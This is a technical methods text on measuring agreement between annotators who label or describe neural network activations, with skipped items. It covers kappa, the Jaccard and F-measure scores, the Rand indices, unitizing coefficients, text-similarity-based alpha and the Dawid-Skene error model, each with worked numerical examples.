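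Activations with fewer than two labels add nothing to observed agreement under any of these methods. In the study by Kim and colleagues, alpha would use the 33 features that two or three experts labelled by hand. This improves on using only the 13 that all three labelled, but it still discards 72% of the labels. Some of the other coefficients would use the discarded labels to estimate how common each category is. Learning more from those labels requires a model of how each expert labels, which a later section covers.

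## Agreement about which activations can be labelled

The coefficients in the last two sections mostly compare the labels that annotators gave. Researchers can also compare which activations annotators looked at but chose not to label. If two annotators skip the same activations, they probably agree on which ones are clear enough to label.

The comparison works only for activations that both annotators saw. Suppose A receives activations 1 to 60, B receives 41 to 100, and each labels everything they receive. Both label 20 of the same activations, and each labels 40 that the other never received. Kappa for whether an activation has a label is −0.67, although neither annotator skipped anything. Researchers should therefore first remove the activations that either annotator never received or never reached.

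### Three scores for the same decisions

In the first section's example, both annotators saw all 100 activations. Ignoring whether they wrote "wing" or "head", their decisions were:

| | B labelled | B skipped | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A labelled | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| A skipped | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The Jaccard index is 70/90, or 0.78, because at least one person labelled 90 activations and both labelled 70 of them.

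Positive agreement is the share of all labels that are on activations both annotators labelled. The annotators gave 160 labels, and 140 of those are on jointly labelled activations, so positive agreement is 140/160 = 0.875. It equals the F-measure, which researchers often use to test search engines. The F-measure combines the share of A's labelled activations that B also labelled with the share of B's that A also labelled. Here both shares are 70/80.

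Kappa for the decision to label or skip is only 0.375. The annotators made the same decision on 80 of the 100 activations, including the ten that both skipped, so observed agreement (Po) is 0.80. Two people who each labelled 80% at random would be expected to agree on 68% (0.8² + 0.2²), so the annotators exceeded chance by 12 percentage points out of a possible 32.

The Jaccard index (J) and the F-measure (F) differ only because F counts each jointly labelled activation twice. They are related by F = 2J/(1 + J), so they always rank pairs of annotators in the same order. Kappa can rank the pairs differently because it also depends on how many activations both annotators skipped.

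### How high the scores would be by chance

Neither J nor F has a chance correction, and both can be high when annotators skip at random. If each person labels a share p of the activations, independently of the other, the expected scores are approximately

J = p² / (2p − p²) = p / (2 − p)

F = 2p² / 2p = p

| Coverage of each annotator | Jaccard index by chance | F-measure by chance |
|---|---|---|
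| 50% | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 0.95 |

At 80% coverage, the index of 0.78 is only 0.11 above chance. Rescaling F so that its chance level becomes 0 gives (0.875 − 0.80)/(1 − 0.80) = 0.375, the same as kappa. Rescaled F always equals kappa if the chance level is calculated from the annotators' own coverage.

*Better to be in agreement than in bad company* (2022), a comparison of agreement measures, proposes rescaling F to 2F − 1, arguing that a neutral result should give an F of about 0.5. That would turn 0.875 into 0.75, which still looks high. But 0.5 is the chance level only when both annotators label about half the activations, and most label more.

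The annotators in the main example agreed on which activations to skip more often than chance would predict. Two people who each skipped 20 activations at random would have about four skips in common, and would have at least ten in common less than once in a thousand tries. The estimate of kappa is still imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.15 to 0.60.

In the bird study by Hamidi-Haines and colleagues, the Jaccard index averaged 0.79. Annotators labelled 60% to 80% of the activations in most species, so chance alone would have produced an index of about 0.43 to 0.67. The observed index corresponds to an F of 0.88 and, at those coverages, a kappa of roughly 0.4 to 0.7. The annotators evidently had similar but not identical ideas of which highlights could be named.

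When coverage is very high, kappa depends on a few skips. Suppose each annotator labels 95 of 100 activations and they have two skips in common. Kappa is 0.37, almost the same as in the main example, and F is 0.97. Reporting negative agreement as well can make kappa easier to interpret. This is the share of both annotators' skips where the other annotator skipped the same activation, and it is 4/10 (0.40) here and 20/40 (0.50) in the main example. These annotators agree almost perfectly on what to label, but they skip so few activations that there is little evidence about whether they agree on what to leave out.

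### Agreement on skips can be a warning

When annotators largely agree about what to skip, the activations they both label are not a random sample. In the earlier example of 60 easy and 40 hard activations, both people tend to skip the hard ones. This gives a kappa of 0.27 for label versus skip and raises agreement on the labels from 0.74 to 0.84.

However, skips can be harmful even when kappa is zero. If A skips hard activations and B labels a random 77% of all activations, their decisions are unrelated and kappa is zero. But the activations they both label are still easier than average because of A's skips, and agreement on those is about 0.80.

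### When the number of skipped activations is arbitrary

Calculating kappa requires a count of the activations that both people skipped, but in some tasks the number of items that both skipped has no clear meaning. *Agreement, the F-Measure, and Reliability in Information Retrieval* (Hripcsak and Rothschild, 2005) discusses studies in which experts search the internet or mark phrases in a text. Nobody knows how many web pages two searchers both passed over. A text has a finite length, but people can divide it into phrases in many ways, so the number of phrases that two readers left unmarked is undefined. The manual for GATE, a program for annotating text, also lists marking names in a text as a task for which kappa is unsuitable.

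Hripcsak and Rothschild recommend positive agreement, or the equivalent F-measure, for such studies. They also show that kappa approaches F as the number of joint negatives (here, activations both annotators skipped) grows. Evans (2025) illustrates this in *F-measure* with two raters who both said yes 227 times and disagreed 81 times. F is 0.849, while kappa rises from 0.675 with 192 joint negatives to almost 0.849 with about 40,000.

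The same problem affects activations because researchers choose the cutoff for significance. A looser cutoff adds weak activations, and annotators may skip nearly all of them. The table below varies only the number of activations that both annotators skipped, keeping the 90 from the main example that at least one of them labelled.

| Skipped by both | Total | Jaccard index | F-measure | F by chance | Kappa |
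|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 0.78 | 0.875 | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.78 | 0.875 | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| 110 | 200 | 0.78 | 0.875 | 0.40 | 0.79 |
| 910 | 1,000 | 0.78 | 0.875 | 0.08 | 0.86 |

A researcher could therefore move kappa from slightly below chance to 0.86 by changing the cutoff, even if both annotators kept all their decisions the same. The choice of cutoff matters in practice because Patel and colleagues' looser cutoff kept several times as many features as their strict one.

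Adding activations that both annotators skip doesn't change the F-measure, but it lowers the F expected by chance. An F of 0.875 is no better than chance if the researcher shows annotators only the 90 activations, but far better than chance if they pick nearly the same 80 from a thousand. If each annotator also labels a few weak highlights that the other skips, F and the Jaccard index both fall.

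Kappa is still useful if the researcher fixes the cutoff for a reason unrelated to the annotators, such as keeping the features that supply 90% of the evidence for a classification. The number of activations that both annotators skipped then doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice. If the cutoff is arbitrary, F or the Jaccard index is better, reported with each annotator's coverage so that readers can work out the chance level.

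### Finding a unit and naming it in text and video

People who annotate speeches or films often have to find the relevant passages, a step researchers call unitizing, before they can categorise them. Two annotators may disagree about where a passage begins, whether it is relevant, or what category it belongs to, so a single agreement score may not show what they disagree about.

Krippendorff adapted alpha to this problem by comparing lengths of text or video. *Replacement of Section 12.4* (Krippendorff, 2014), an update to his textbook, describes three related coefficients. The binary version of u-alpha measures agreement about which stretches are relevant and ignores their categories. Cu-alpha measures agreement about categories, using only the stretches that both people marked. The general version of u-alpha combines the two by treating unmarked stretches as another category.

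A list of activations is simpler because the units already exist. In the software manual *Krippendorff's Alpha-reliabilities for Unitizing a Continuum*, Mathet (2016) explains that the program places the items in such a list end to end and gives each a length of 1. The table below applies the coefficients to the main example, alongside Krippendorff's own example of two observers who divided a recording or text 76 units long.

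| What the coefficient compares | Krippendorff's example | The 100 activations |
|---|---|---|
| Marked or unmarked (binary u-alpha) | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Categories where both marked (cu-alpha) | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Both together (u-alpha) | 0.34 | 0.53 |

For the activations, the u-alpha coefficients are nearly the same as scores from simpler methods. Binary u-alpha is close to the kappa for label versus skip, cu-alpha is close to alpha on the jointly labelled activations, and u-alpha is close to the kappa that treats blanks as a category. The coefficients are mainly useful here for showing how that last score, 0.53, combines fairly good agreement about names with weaker agreement about which activations to name.

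Krippendorff also reports how much material each coefficient covers. Binary u-alpha and u-alpha cover all of it, but in his example cu-alpha covers only the 39% that both observers marked. (He prints 29%, but his fraction is 60/152.) In the main example, cu-alpha covers 70% of the activations. Studies of activations could easily report this percentage beside every agreement score.

With three or more annotators, cu-alpha can differ from ordinary alpha because it gives every pair of labels the same weight. In Krippendorff's example of 12 units with seven missing labels, cu-alpha is 0.715 and ordinary alpha is 0.743.

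### Gamma and gamma-cat

Coefficients based on length give long passages more weight than short ones. *The Agreement Measure γcat a Complement to γ Focused on Categorization* (Mathet, 2017) gives the example of two annotators who mark "Barack Hussein Obama II" and "Obama" in a text. They agree on the category of the long name but not the short one, so they agree on half of the names but on 80% of the marked words.

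Gamma, which Mathet developed with two colleagues, compares whole units instead. The software first works out which of one annotator's units corresponds to which of another's. It gives each possible pairing a cost that grows with the difference in position and category, and each unit without a partner a cost of 1. It then chooses the set of pairings with the lowest average cost. To correct for chance, it repeats the calculation on randomly rearranged annotations and takes

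γ = 1 − observed cost / expected cost

Gamma therefore falls if annotators place units differently, categorise them differently, or mark units that others miss. Gamma-cat uses the same pairings but scores only the categories, and treats a unit without a partner as a missing value. If one annotator marks 100 units and another marks 50 of them, giving each the same category as the first annotator did, gamma-cat is 1 and the Jaccard index of the two sets of marked units is 0.5.

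Mathet recommends reading the two scores together. A high gamma-cat with a lower gamma means that annotators disagree mainly about where the units are or whether they exist, while a gamma above gamma-cat suggests that they disagree mainly about the categories. In an example with three annotators, gamma was 0.29 and gamma-cat was 0.36, and Mathet concluded that the annotators needed to improve at both identifying units and categorizing them.

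For a fixed list of activations, the software doesn't need to search for pairings. Mathet tested this case by placing Krippendorff's 12 units along a line, and gamma-cat came out between 0.74 and 0.76, close to alpha's 0.743. In the main example, gamma-cat should be about 0.72. Gamma's average disagreement before chance correction would be 30/90, from ten pairs of mismatched labels and 20 labels without a partner. This assumes the activations are placed far enough apart that the software can't pair neighbours. The chance correction makes little sense here, because it moves units to new positions and the order of a list of activations is arbitrary. Gamma would be more useful if annotators had to mark which words or image regions a feature responds to.

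Mathet also tested gamma-cat by deleting units from otherwise identical annotations, and the score stayed at 1. This shows that missing units don't lower the score, but the test could not show whether they can raise it, because the annotations contained no category disagreements to delete. If annotators skip activations they would have disagreed about, gamma-cat will be too high, as will any other score that uses only the jointly labelled activations.

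### One combined score or two separate ones

Multiplying the Jaccard index by agreement on the jointly labelled activations gives a combined score, which is 0.62 for the bird study and 60/90, or 0.67, for the main example.

The combined score suits a reader who wants to know how often a second annotator would confirm a label. It also prevents one annotator from raising the score alone by skipping difficult activations. Suppose B skips the ten activations on which he and A would have disagreed. Agreement on the jointly labelled activations rises from 0.86 to 1, but the combined score is still 60/90 because A's ten labels are unmatched. If both annotators skip those ten, however, the combined score rises to 60/80.

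The disadvantage is that very different pairs of annotators can have the same combined score:

| | Labelled by either | Labelled by both | Matching | Jaccard index | Agreement where both labelled | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 90 | 70 | 60 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Different skips, similar names | 90 | 63 | 60 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| Same skips, different names | 90 | 90 | 60 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

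The annotators in the middle row need clearer instructions about when to skip, and those in the bottom row need clearer definitions of the labels. A researcher with only the combined score could not tell which problem to fix. The combined score also counts a disagreement whenever one annotator skips an activation that the other labels, whatever the reason.

The combined score should also be compared with its own chance level. If A and B in the main example had assigned "wing", "head" and blanks at random, each as often as they actually did, they would have given matching labels to about 32% of the activations, and at least one of them would have labelled 96%. The chance level is therefore 32/96, or about one third, so a combined score of 0.67 is about halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

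Separate scores are the better default for most studies of activations, because readers can calculate the combined score from them but not the other way around. If researchers publish the full table for each pair of annotators, including the number of activations that both saw and skipped, readers can do every calculation in this section.

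## Comparing groupings and free-text names over different activations

Most of the coefficients described so far require annotators to share the same categories. When annotators make their own groups, one person's "wing" may contain activations that another divides between "open wing" and "body", so the researcher can't simply count matching labels. Hamidi-Haines and colleagues matched whole groups by their contents, using D-family matching. A more common approach is to look at pairs of activations and ignore the names of the groups.

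### The Rand index

For every pair of activations, the Rand index checks whether each annotator put the two in the same group. The annotators agree on a pair if both put the two activations together or both kept them apart. In an invented example, annotators A and B both saw ten activations and left some of them blank:

| Activations | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | wing | open wing |
| 4 | wing | body |
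| 5, 6 | eye | eye |
| 7 | wing | – |
| 8 | eye | – |
| 9 | – | open wing |
| 10 | – | – |

The six jointly labelled activations form 15 pairs. Let a be the number of pairs that both annotators put together, b the number that only A put together, c the number that only B put together, and d the number that both kept apart. Here a is 4, b is 3 (activation 4 paired with 1, 2 and 3), c is 0 and d is 8. The index is

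Rand = (a + d) / (a + b + c + d) = 12/15 = 0.80

The Rand index tends to be high whatever the annotators do, because the members of most pairs belong to different groups in both groupings, which makes d large. Warrens and van der Hoef (2022), in *Understanding the Adjusted Rand Index and Other Partition Comparison Indices*, expect values between about 0.70 and 1.00 in general.

The adjusted Rand index corrects for chance agreement. It equals Cohen's kappa calculated on pairs, with "together" and "apart" as the two categories. A put 7 of the 15 pairs together and B put 4 together, so chance agreement is (7/15)(4/15) + (8/15)(11/15) = 0.516. The adjusted index is (0.80 − 0.516)/(1 − 0.516), or 0.59.

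Large groups dominate the adjusted index, because a group twice as large has about four times as many pairs. Warrens and van der Hoef illustrate this with two groups of 20 objects and two groups of 8. The index is 0.90 when two groupings match perfectly on the large groups and completely mix up the small ones, but 0.36 in the reverse case. Skipping makes this worse, because a group that loses half of its jointly labelled activations keeps only about a quarter of its pairs.

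Warrens and van der Hoef therefore recommend a separate score for each group. Before chance correction, a group's score is the share of its pairs of activations that the other annotator also put together. The score is 3/6 for A's "wing" and 1/1 for A's "eye".

### Three ways to treat the blanks

Both versions of the Rand index require the two groupings to cover the same activations. To meet this requirement, a researcher can drop every activation that either annotator left blank, put each annotator's blanks in one group, or treat each blank as its own group. The last column of the table shows what would happen if both annotators had skipped activations 7 to 10.

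| Treatment of blanks | Rand | Adjusted Rand | Adjusted Rand if both skip 7 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| One common group | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| Each its own group | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.69 |

Dropping the blanks gives 0.59 in both cases, because the six jointly labelled activations don't change. Under the other two treatments, the score also depends on whether the annotators skipped the same activations. Putting the blanks in a common group lowers the score more when the skips differ and raises it more when they coincide, because it treats every pair of an annotator's blanks as if the annotator had grouped them together.

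The best way to treat a blank depends on the reason for it, as it did for kappa. Blanks that mean "noise" can go in one common group, although two patches of noise need not resemble each other. An activation that the annotator understood but could not match with any other can go in a group of its own. The researcher should drop activations that an annotator never received.

### Indices for groupings of different sets

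Cugmas and Ferligoj (2018), in *Comparing Two Partitions of Non-Equal Sets of Units*, adapted the Rand index to groups whose members change over time, such as research teams. They call units that appear only in the earlier grouping "outgoers" and those only in the later one "newcomers". If we treat A's grouping as the earlier one, activations 7 and 8 are outgoers and activation 9 is a newcomer. Activation 10 is in neither set, so it is excluded.

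The Modified Rand Index takes the number of pairs of shared units on which the groupings agree and divides it by the number of pairs among all the units in either grouping. In the example that is 12/36, or 0.33. This equals the ordinary Rand index, 0.80, multiplied by the share of pairs that lie within the shared set, 15/36. That share is close to the square of the Jaccard index, so the Modified Rand Index penalises gaps more heavily than the combined score in the previous section, which multiplies agreement by the Jaccard index itself.

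Cugmas and Ferligoj also modified the two Wallace indices, which treat splitting and merging differently. On the jointly labelled activations, the ordinary Wallace indices are:

W1 = a / (a + b) = 4/7 = 0.57

W2 = a / (a + c) = 4/4 = 1

W2 is 1 because A also put together every pair that B put together, so B only divided A's groups more finely. The modified versions add pairs that involve newcomers or outgoers to the denominators, which gives 4/13 and 4/8. Readers can't tell from 4/8 that B only divided A's groups, so the ordinary versions are more useful for detecting this kind of difference.

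In simulations with random groupings, the average Modified Rand Index changed with the number of groups. Cugmas and Ferligoj correct for this by repeatedly shuffling the units, averaging the resulting scores, and rescaling the index so that this average becomes 0. After correction, random groupings scored about 0 on average. The correction lowers the 0.33 in the example to about 0.13.

The index can't reach 1 if there are newcomers or outgoers, even when the shared units are grouped identically. In one of the article's test cases, the shared units were in identical groups but the corrected index was only 0.34. The article also compares teams of Slovenian microbiologists and immunologists in two successive decades. The ordinary adjusted Rand index appears to have been 0.88, although the article's table seems to label it as modified. Four of the modified Wallace indices ranged from 0.16 to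 0.32. The researchers who stayed were mostly still in the same teams, but many others had joined or left.

It is reasonable for the index to fall when a researcher leaves a team, because the departure changes the team. But an annotator may leave an activation unlabelled only because they ran out of time. The modified indices therefore suit studies in which failing to label an activation counts as a failure to agree.

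### Separate scores for groups and noise

Marchetti and Zhou (2014), in *Iterative Subsampling in Solution Path Clustering of Noisy Big Data*, evaluated software that sorts data points into groups and sets some aside as noise. They compared its output with the true answer using two adjusted Rand indices.

ARIc, the index for groups, uses only the points that the software put in a group. True noise counts as one more category, so the score falls if the software split a group, merged two groups or put noise in a group. ARIn, the index for noise, tests whether the software set aside points that belonged in a group. It leaves out noise that the software put in groups, because ARIc already penalises that mistake.

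A comparison of two annotators has no true answer to score against, so the researcher must choose one annotator as the reference. In the ten-activation example, ARIc is 0.36 with A as the reference and 0.25 with B, while ARIn is 0.22 with A and 0.46 with B. Researchers should report both directions unless one annotator is an authority, such as an expert whose labels are used to check a crowd worker's.

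Marchetti and Zhou tested clustering software, rather than the indices, on simulated datasets of 10,000 to 100,000 points, of which 10% to 90% were noise. Their results still show why two scores can be useful. A competing program separated noise well even when there was a lot of it, but split the true groups into many pieces. A single score could have hidden that difference. Two annotators might similarly agree on which highlights are noise but sort the rest differently.

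### A best-match score with a term for blanks

*A Pragmatic Method for Comparing Clusterings with Overlaps and Outliers* (DeWolfe, Prałat and Théberge, 2026) proposes a score that treats A and B equally. It also lets an activation belong to several groups, which suits a highlight that covers both a wing and an eye. Outliers are items that belong to no group.

For each of A's groups, the method finds the group of B's with the highest Jaccard index. "Wing" has five activations and "open wing" has four, with three in common, so their index is 3/6. A's "eye" and B's "eye" have an index of 2/3. The average, weighted by the size of A's groups, is

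(5 × 0.50 + 3 × 0.67) / 8 = 0.56

Next, the method compares the outliers. A left two activations blank and B left three, with one in common, so the Jaccard index is 1/4. A's outliers are 20% of the ten activations, so the score from A's side is 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.56 = 0.50. The same steps from B's side give 0.43, and the final score is the average, 0.46.

When the annotators skip different activations, blanks lower this score twice, by reducing the overlap between the outliers and between the groups. "Wing" and "open wing" would have an index of 3/4 rather than 3/6 if A had not labelled activation 7 and B had not labelled activation 9.

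| Score | Blanks as in the example | Both skip 7 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Modified Rand Index | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| ARIc (A as reference) | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| ARIn (A as reference) | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| Best match with outliers | 0.46 | 0.88 |

With this method, researchers can mark an activation as an outlier if it is noise, or put it in a group of one if it is not similar to any other. DeWolfe and colleagues assume that both groupings cover the same items, so researchers must first remove any activations that one annotator did not receive.

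They tested the score in five kinds of simulation. Three used 1,024 objects without outliers or overlaps, and varied how many objects changed groups, how unequal the groups were, or how many groups there were. The fourth used overlapping groups. In the fifth, they created outliers by shrinking every group around its centre, and compared the results with groups shrunk to half their original size. The score behaved as they expected in all five. The outlier test was fairly easy, though, because the groupings differed only in how far each group extended, whereas annotators can skip different activations and also disagree about how to sort the rest.

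### Finding the chance level by shuffling

Neither DeWolfe and colleagues' score nor D-family matching corrects for chance. Both search for the best match, so they find some overlap even between random groupings. DeWolfe and colleagues expected their score to level off above zero as they shuffled more objects between groups, and it did.

A researcher can find the chance level for any such score by shuffling:

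1. Keep A's labels in place and randomly reassign B's labels among the jointly labelled activations, leaving every blank where it is.
2. Calculate the score again.
3. Repeat this about a thousand times and take the average as the baseline.
4. Rescale the real score as (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

The share of shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels also shows how easily chance could explain the result.

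In the first section's example of 100 activations, one-to-one matching gives an agreement of 60/70, or 0.86. Each annotator called 35 of the 70 jointly labelled activations "wing" and 35 "head". Shuffled labels would match about 55% of the time, slightly more than half because the method can pair A's "wing" with B's "head" when that fits better. Correcting for this baseline gives 0.68, close to the kappa of 0.71. If each annotator had instead put 60 activations in one group and ten in the other, the baseline would be 0.76, and an agreement of 0.86 would be much less impressive.

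In the same example, the D = 2 score is 1 for both the real labels and nearly every shuffle, so it gives no information about agreement.

Hamidi-Haines and colleagues did not publish a baseline, but we can roughly estimate one for the pair of annotators in their workshop drawing. If the shared activations were spread across the groups in the same proportions as all the labelled ones, shuffled labels would match at least 31% of the time on average. The actual one-to-one score was 0.75, so these two annotators agreed far more than expected by chance.

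Leaving the blanks in place keeps the overlap between annotators fixed, so the baseline reflects only how they sorted the activations. Cugmas and Ferligoj's shuffles also move the newcomers and outgoers, which mixes agreement about which activations to label with agreement about how to group them.

Shuffling keeps the size of every group fixed, which is one of several ways to set the chance baseline. *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity* (Gates and Ahn, 2017) compares it with drawing at random from all groupings with the same number of groups, or from all possible groupings. For the six jointly labelled activations in the ten-activation example, the adjusted Rand index is 0.59 with fixed sizes, 0.59 with a fixed number of groups and 0.48 with all groupings. Gates and Ahn found that the choice can change which pairs of groupings look most similar. Fixed sizes are a sensible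 default for annotators, because the baseline then accounts for some people tending to make a few large groups and others many small ones.

### Three descriptions for each of 20,000 units

Grouping scores don't depend on what annotators call their groups, so comparing free-text descriptions requires a measure of whether two texts mean the same thing. The largest test case for activations comes from *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), which introduced MILAN, software that describes the units of image networks. To train it, the researchers collected 60,000 human descriptions of about 20,000 units in seven networks.

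Three workers on Mechanical Turk described each unit. Each worker saw the 15 images that activated the unit most strongly, with the active regions highlighted, and wrote one sentence summarising what the regions showed. Workers were told that the regions might show several different things. For one unit, the descriptions included "whiskers of animals and flowers" and "lines radiating out from a common nucleus". These may describe the same pattern, but they share no important words.

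The researchers measured agreement with BERTScore, which uses a language model to turn each word into a list of numbers that depends on its context. It then pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text and averages the similarities, so "nose" can partly match "beak".

Raw scores usually fall in a narrow range. *BERTScore* (2019) therefore proposes rescaling them as (R − b)/(1 − b), where R is the raw score and b is the average score for a million random pairs of sentences from the web. If b were 0.85, for example, a raw score of 0.88 would become 0.20.

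| Network and training images | Workers with each other | MILAN with workers |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| AlexNet, Places365 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| ResNet152, ImageNet | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| ResNet152, Places365 | 0.17 | 0.31 |

Across all seven networks, agreement between workers, measured by BERTScore, ranged from 0.17 to 0.27. The scores are probably rescaled, since raw BERTScores are rarely so low. BERTScore measures how similar two texts are, so these scores don't mean that workers agreed on about a fifth of the units.

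MILAN's descriptions were closer to the workers' than the workers' were to each other, although it had not been trained on the network it was describing. This doesn't show that MILAN described the units more accurately. In the paper's tests, its descriptions were shorter than the workers' (2.7 words against 4.5) and used about 1,000 different words rather than 4,600. Short, common phrases may resemble many human descriptions without being specific. The two columns may also combine the three human descriptions in different ways.

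Random web sentences are a poor baseline for these texts. Descriptions of image units are all short and often mention edges, colours or animals, so even descriptions of unrelated units should score above 0. Shuffling the descriptions between units gives a better baseline, preferably within the same layer, since *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* found that the mix of nouns and adjectives varied by layer.

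Workers had to write a description even when a unit's regions had little in common, and the agreement figures include those units. Every unit has three descriptions, so skipping could not inflate the agreement.

### Alpha with a distance between texts

*Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks* (Braylan, Alonso and Lease, 2022) includes the chance level in the score by using Krippendorff's alpha with any suitable distance between labels. Observed disagreement (Do) is the average distance between labels on the same item, and chance disagreement (De) is the average distance between labels on different items. For descriptions of activations, De estimates the chance level, as shuffling does.

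A blank adds no distances, so an activation with only one description has no effect on Do, though that description can still help to estimate De. Braylan and colleagues average over all pairs of labels, which gives more weight to activations with more descriptions. If annotators skip difficult activations, Do therefore gives too much weight to easy ones, as pair weights did for categories.

Alpha depends heavily on the choice of distance. Braylan and colleagues tested four distances on the same set of crowdsourced translations from Japanese into English:

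| Distance based on | Alpha | Sigma |
|---|---|---|
| Letters to change (Levenshtein) | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| Shared phrases (BLEU) | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| Shared phrases, adapted to single sentences (GLEU) | 0.17 | 0.81 |
| BERTScore | 0.45 | 0.90 |

Counting changed letters is the crudest of the four methods, but it gives a higher alpha than BLEU or GLEU. Researchers can't compare alphas computed with different distance measures, or judge them by a cutoff that Krippendorff suggested for simpler labels.

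Braylan and colleagues propose sigma as an alternative that is easier to interpret. Sigma is the share of distances between annotations of the same item that are smaller than about 95% of the distances between annotations of different items. Using distances based on BERTScore, 90% of the pairs of translations of the same sentence met this criterion. If annotators wrote descriptions at random, about 5% of pairs would meet it.

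Sigma suits collections of clearly different features, so it may work less well for activations, where different features can deserve almost the same name. Of the 722 expert-named features from *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, 193 have one of five similar names: "plural nouns", "plural animate nouns", "plural inanimate nouns", "plural NPs" (noun phrases) or "plural subjects". Two features chosen at random would both have one of these names about 7% of the time. If one annotator called a feature "plural nouns" and another called it "plural animate nouns", the distance between the names might therefore fail the 5% test, even though the annotators nearly agree.

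Choosing a suitable distance can also fix a problem in the bird study, where "wing and eye" counted as compatible with both "wing" and "eye". Braylan and colleagues describe a distance for labels that list several things. The researcher measures the distance from each thing on one list to the nearest thing on the other and averages these distances, then does the same in the other direction and averages the two results. If different words are 1 apart, "wing and eye" is 0.25 from both "wing" and "eye", so it only partly matches each of them, while "wing" and "eye" are 1 apart.

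Researchers should remove blanks before computing any of these measures. Some spreadsheets store a blank as "N/A" or "unclear", and text-similarity software will treat two blanks stored the same way as a perfect match.

### Recent comparisons of feature descriptions

Researchers now use the same measures on descriptions written by language models. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) compares the descriptions that an automated system gives the same feature under different settings. It uses BERTScore and a simpler measure that turns each whole description into one list of numbers and compares the lists. The two measures gave highly consistent results, so the choice between them matters less, but both rely on language models and could share the same errors.

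*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* also includes a prompt for paraphrasing a description. Researchers could use the similarity between paraphrases as a realistic upper limit when scoring agreement between annotators. If two paraphrases typically score 0.6 and shuffled descriptions score 0.1, then a score of 0.4 between two annotators is 60% of the way from chance to complete agreement in meaning.

Annotators' descriptions can be similar without identifying the features they describe. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* proposes a test in which a language model uses a description to tell passages that activate the feature from passages that activate a similar one. A description that fits both features equally well would score about 0.5. Researchers could apply this test to each annotator's descriptions, including those for activations that nobody else labelled.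 Two annotators who both write "plural nouns" might both score poorly, even though their wording is identical.

Annotators can also rate the same description instead of writing their own. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the two researchers' plausibility ratings had a rank correlation of 0.865. Ratings are easy to compare and leave fewer blanks, because judging a description is easier than inventing one. But two people can find a description plausible when neither would have thought of it, so agreement on ratings doesn't show that they would have named the feature the same way.

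## Statistical models that also use activations labelled by one person

In the study by Kim and colleagues, most of the features that experts labelled by hand have only one label. Agreement coefficients make little or no use of these labels, but a statistical model can use them. The researcher specifies how labels might arise, for example from what an activation shows and from each annotator's habits, and fits the model to every label in the table. The fitted model then estimates the probability that two annotators would agree on an activation that only one or neither of them labelled.

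### A hidden category and an error table for each annotator

The best-known model of this kind comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, estimated how often observers made mistakes in patient records when nobody knew the correct entries. Applied to activations, their model has three parts:

- Each activation i has one true category, zᵢ, which nobody observes.
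- Each category k has a prevalence, πₖ, the share of activations that belong to it.
- Each annotator j has an error table. Its entry θⱼ(k, l) is the chance that j writes l when the true category is k.

The model also assumes that annotators make their mistakes independently once the true category is fixed.

If the researcher knew the true categories, it would be easy to count each annotator's errors, and if the researcher knew the error tables, it would be easy to work out the likely categories. The estimation alternates between these two calculations, usually starting from the votes. One step uses the current prevalences and error tables to find how probable each category is for each activation:

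P(zᵢ = k) ∝ πₖ × Π θⱼ(k, yᵢⱼ)

Here yᵢⱼ is annotator j's label for activation i, and Π multiplies only over the annotators who labelled that activation, so missing labels don't affect the result. The researcher rescales the results into probabilities that add up to 1. The other step uses those probabilities as fractional counts to recalculate the prevalences and error tables. The researcher repeats the two steps, a procedure that Dawid and Skene call "slow but sure", until the numbers stop changing.

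The model can favour a category that most annotators did not choose. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example in which two of three annotators choose category 1 and the third chooses category 2. Only 20% of items belong to category 1, and the two annotators who chose it wrongly assign 40% and 30% of category 2 items to it. The third annotator is more accurate. The model therefore gives category 1 a probability of 0.11.

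Once the researcher has the error tables, the predicted agreement between annotators A and B is

Σₖ πₖ Σₗ θ_A(k, l) θ_B(k, l)

For each true category, the inner sum is the chance that both people choose the same label, right or wrong. If A has labelled activation i as l and B has not labelled it, the chance that B would also choose l is Σₖ P(zᵢ = k) θ_B(k, l).

### One round on six activations

The small table from the section on coefficients for several annotators shows how this works. Each activation's starting probability of "wing" is the share of its labels that are "wing".

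| Activation | A | B | C | Chance of wing at the start | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | W | W | – | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | W | W | W | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | H | – | H | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| 4 | H | W | H | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| 5 | – | – | W | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 | H | H | – | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The prevalence of wings is the average of the starting column, 0.56. To fill in A's error table, the researcher adds up the wing probabilities of the five activations that A labelled, which gives 2.33. The activations that A labelled "wing" account for 2 of that 2.33, so A wrote "wing" for 86% of the wings. A wrote "head" for every head. C's table is the same. B wrote "wing" for every wing, but also for 40% of the heads.

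Using these tables changes the result for activation 4. If it shows a wing, A and C both made an uncommon mistake, and the product is 0.56 × 0.14 × 1 × 0.14 = 0.011. If it shows a head, only B was wrong, and the product is 0.44 × 1 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.178. The chance of a wing is therefore 0.011/0.189, or 0.06.

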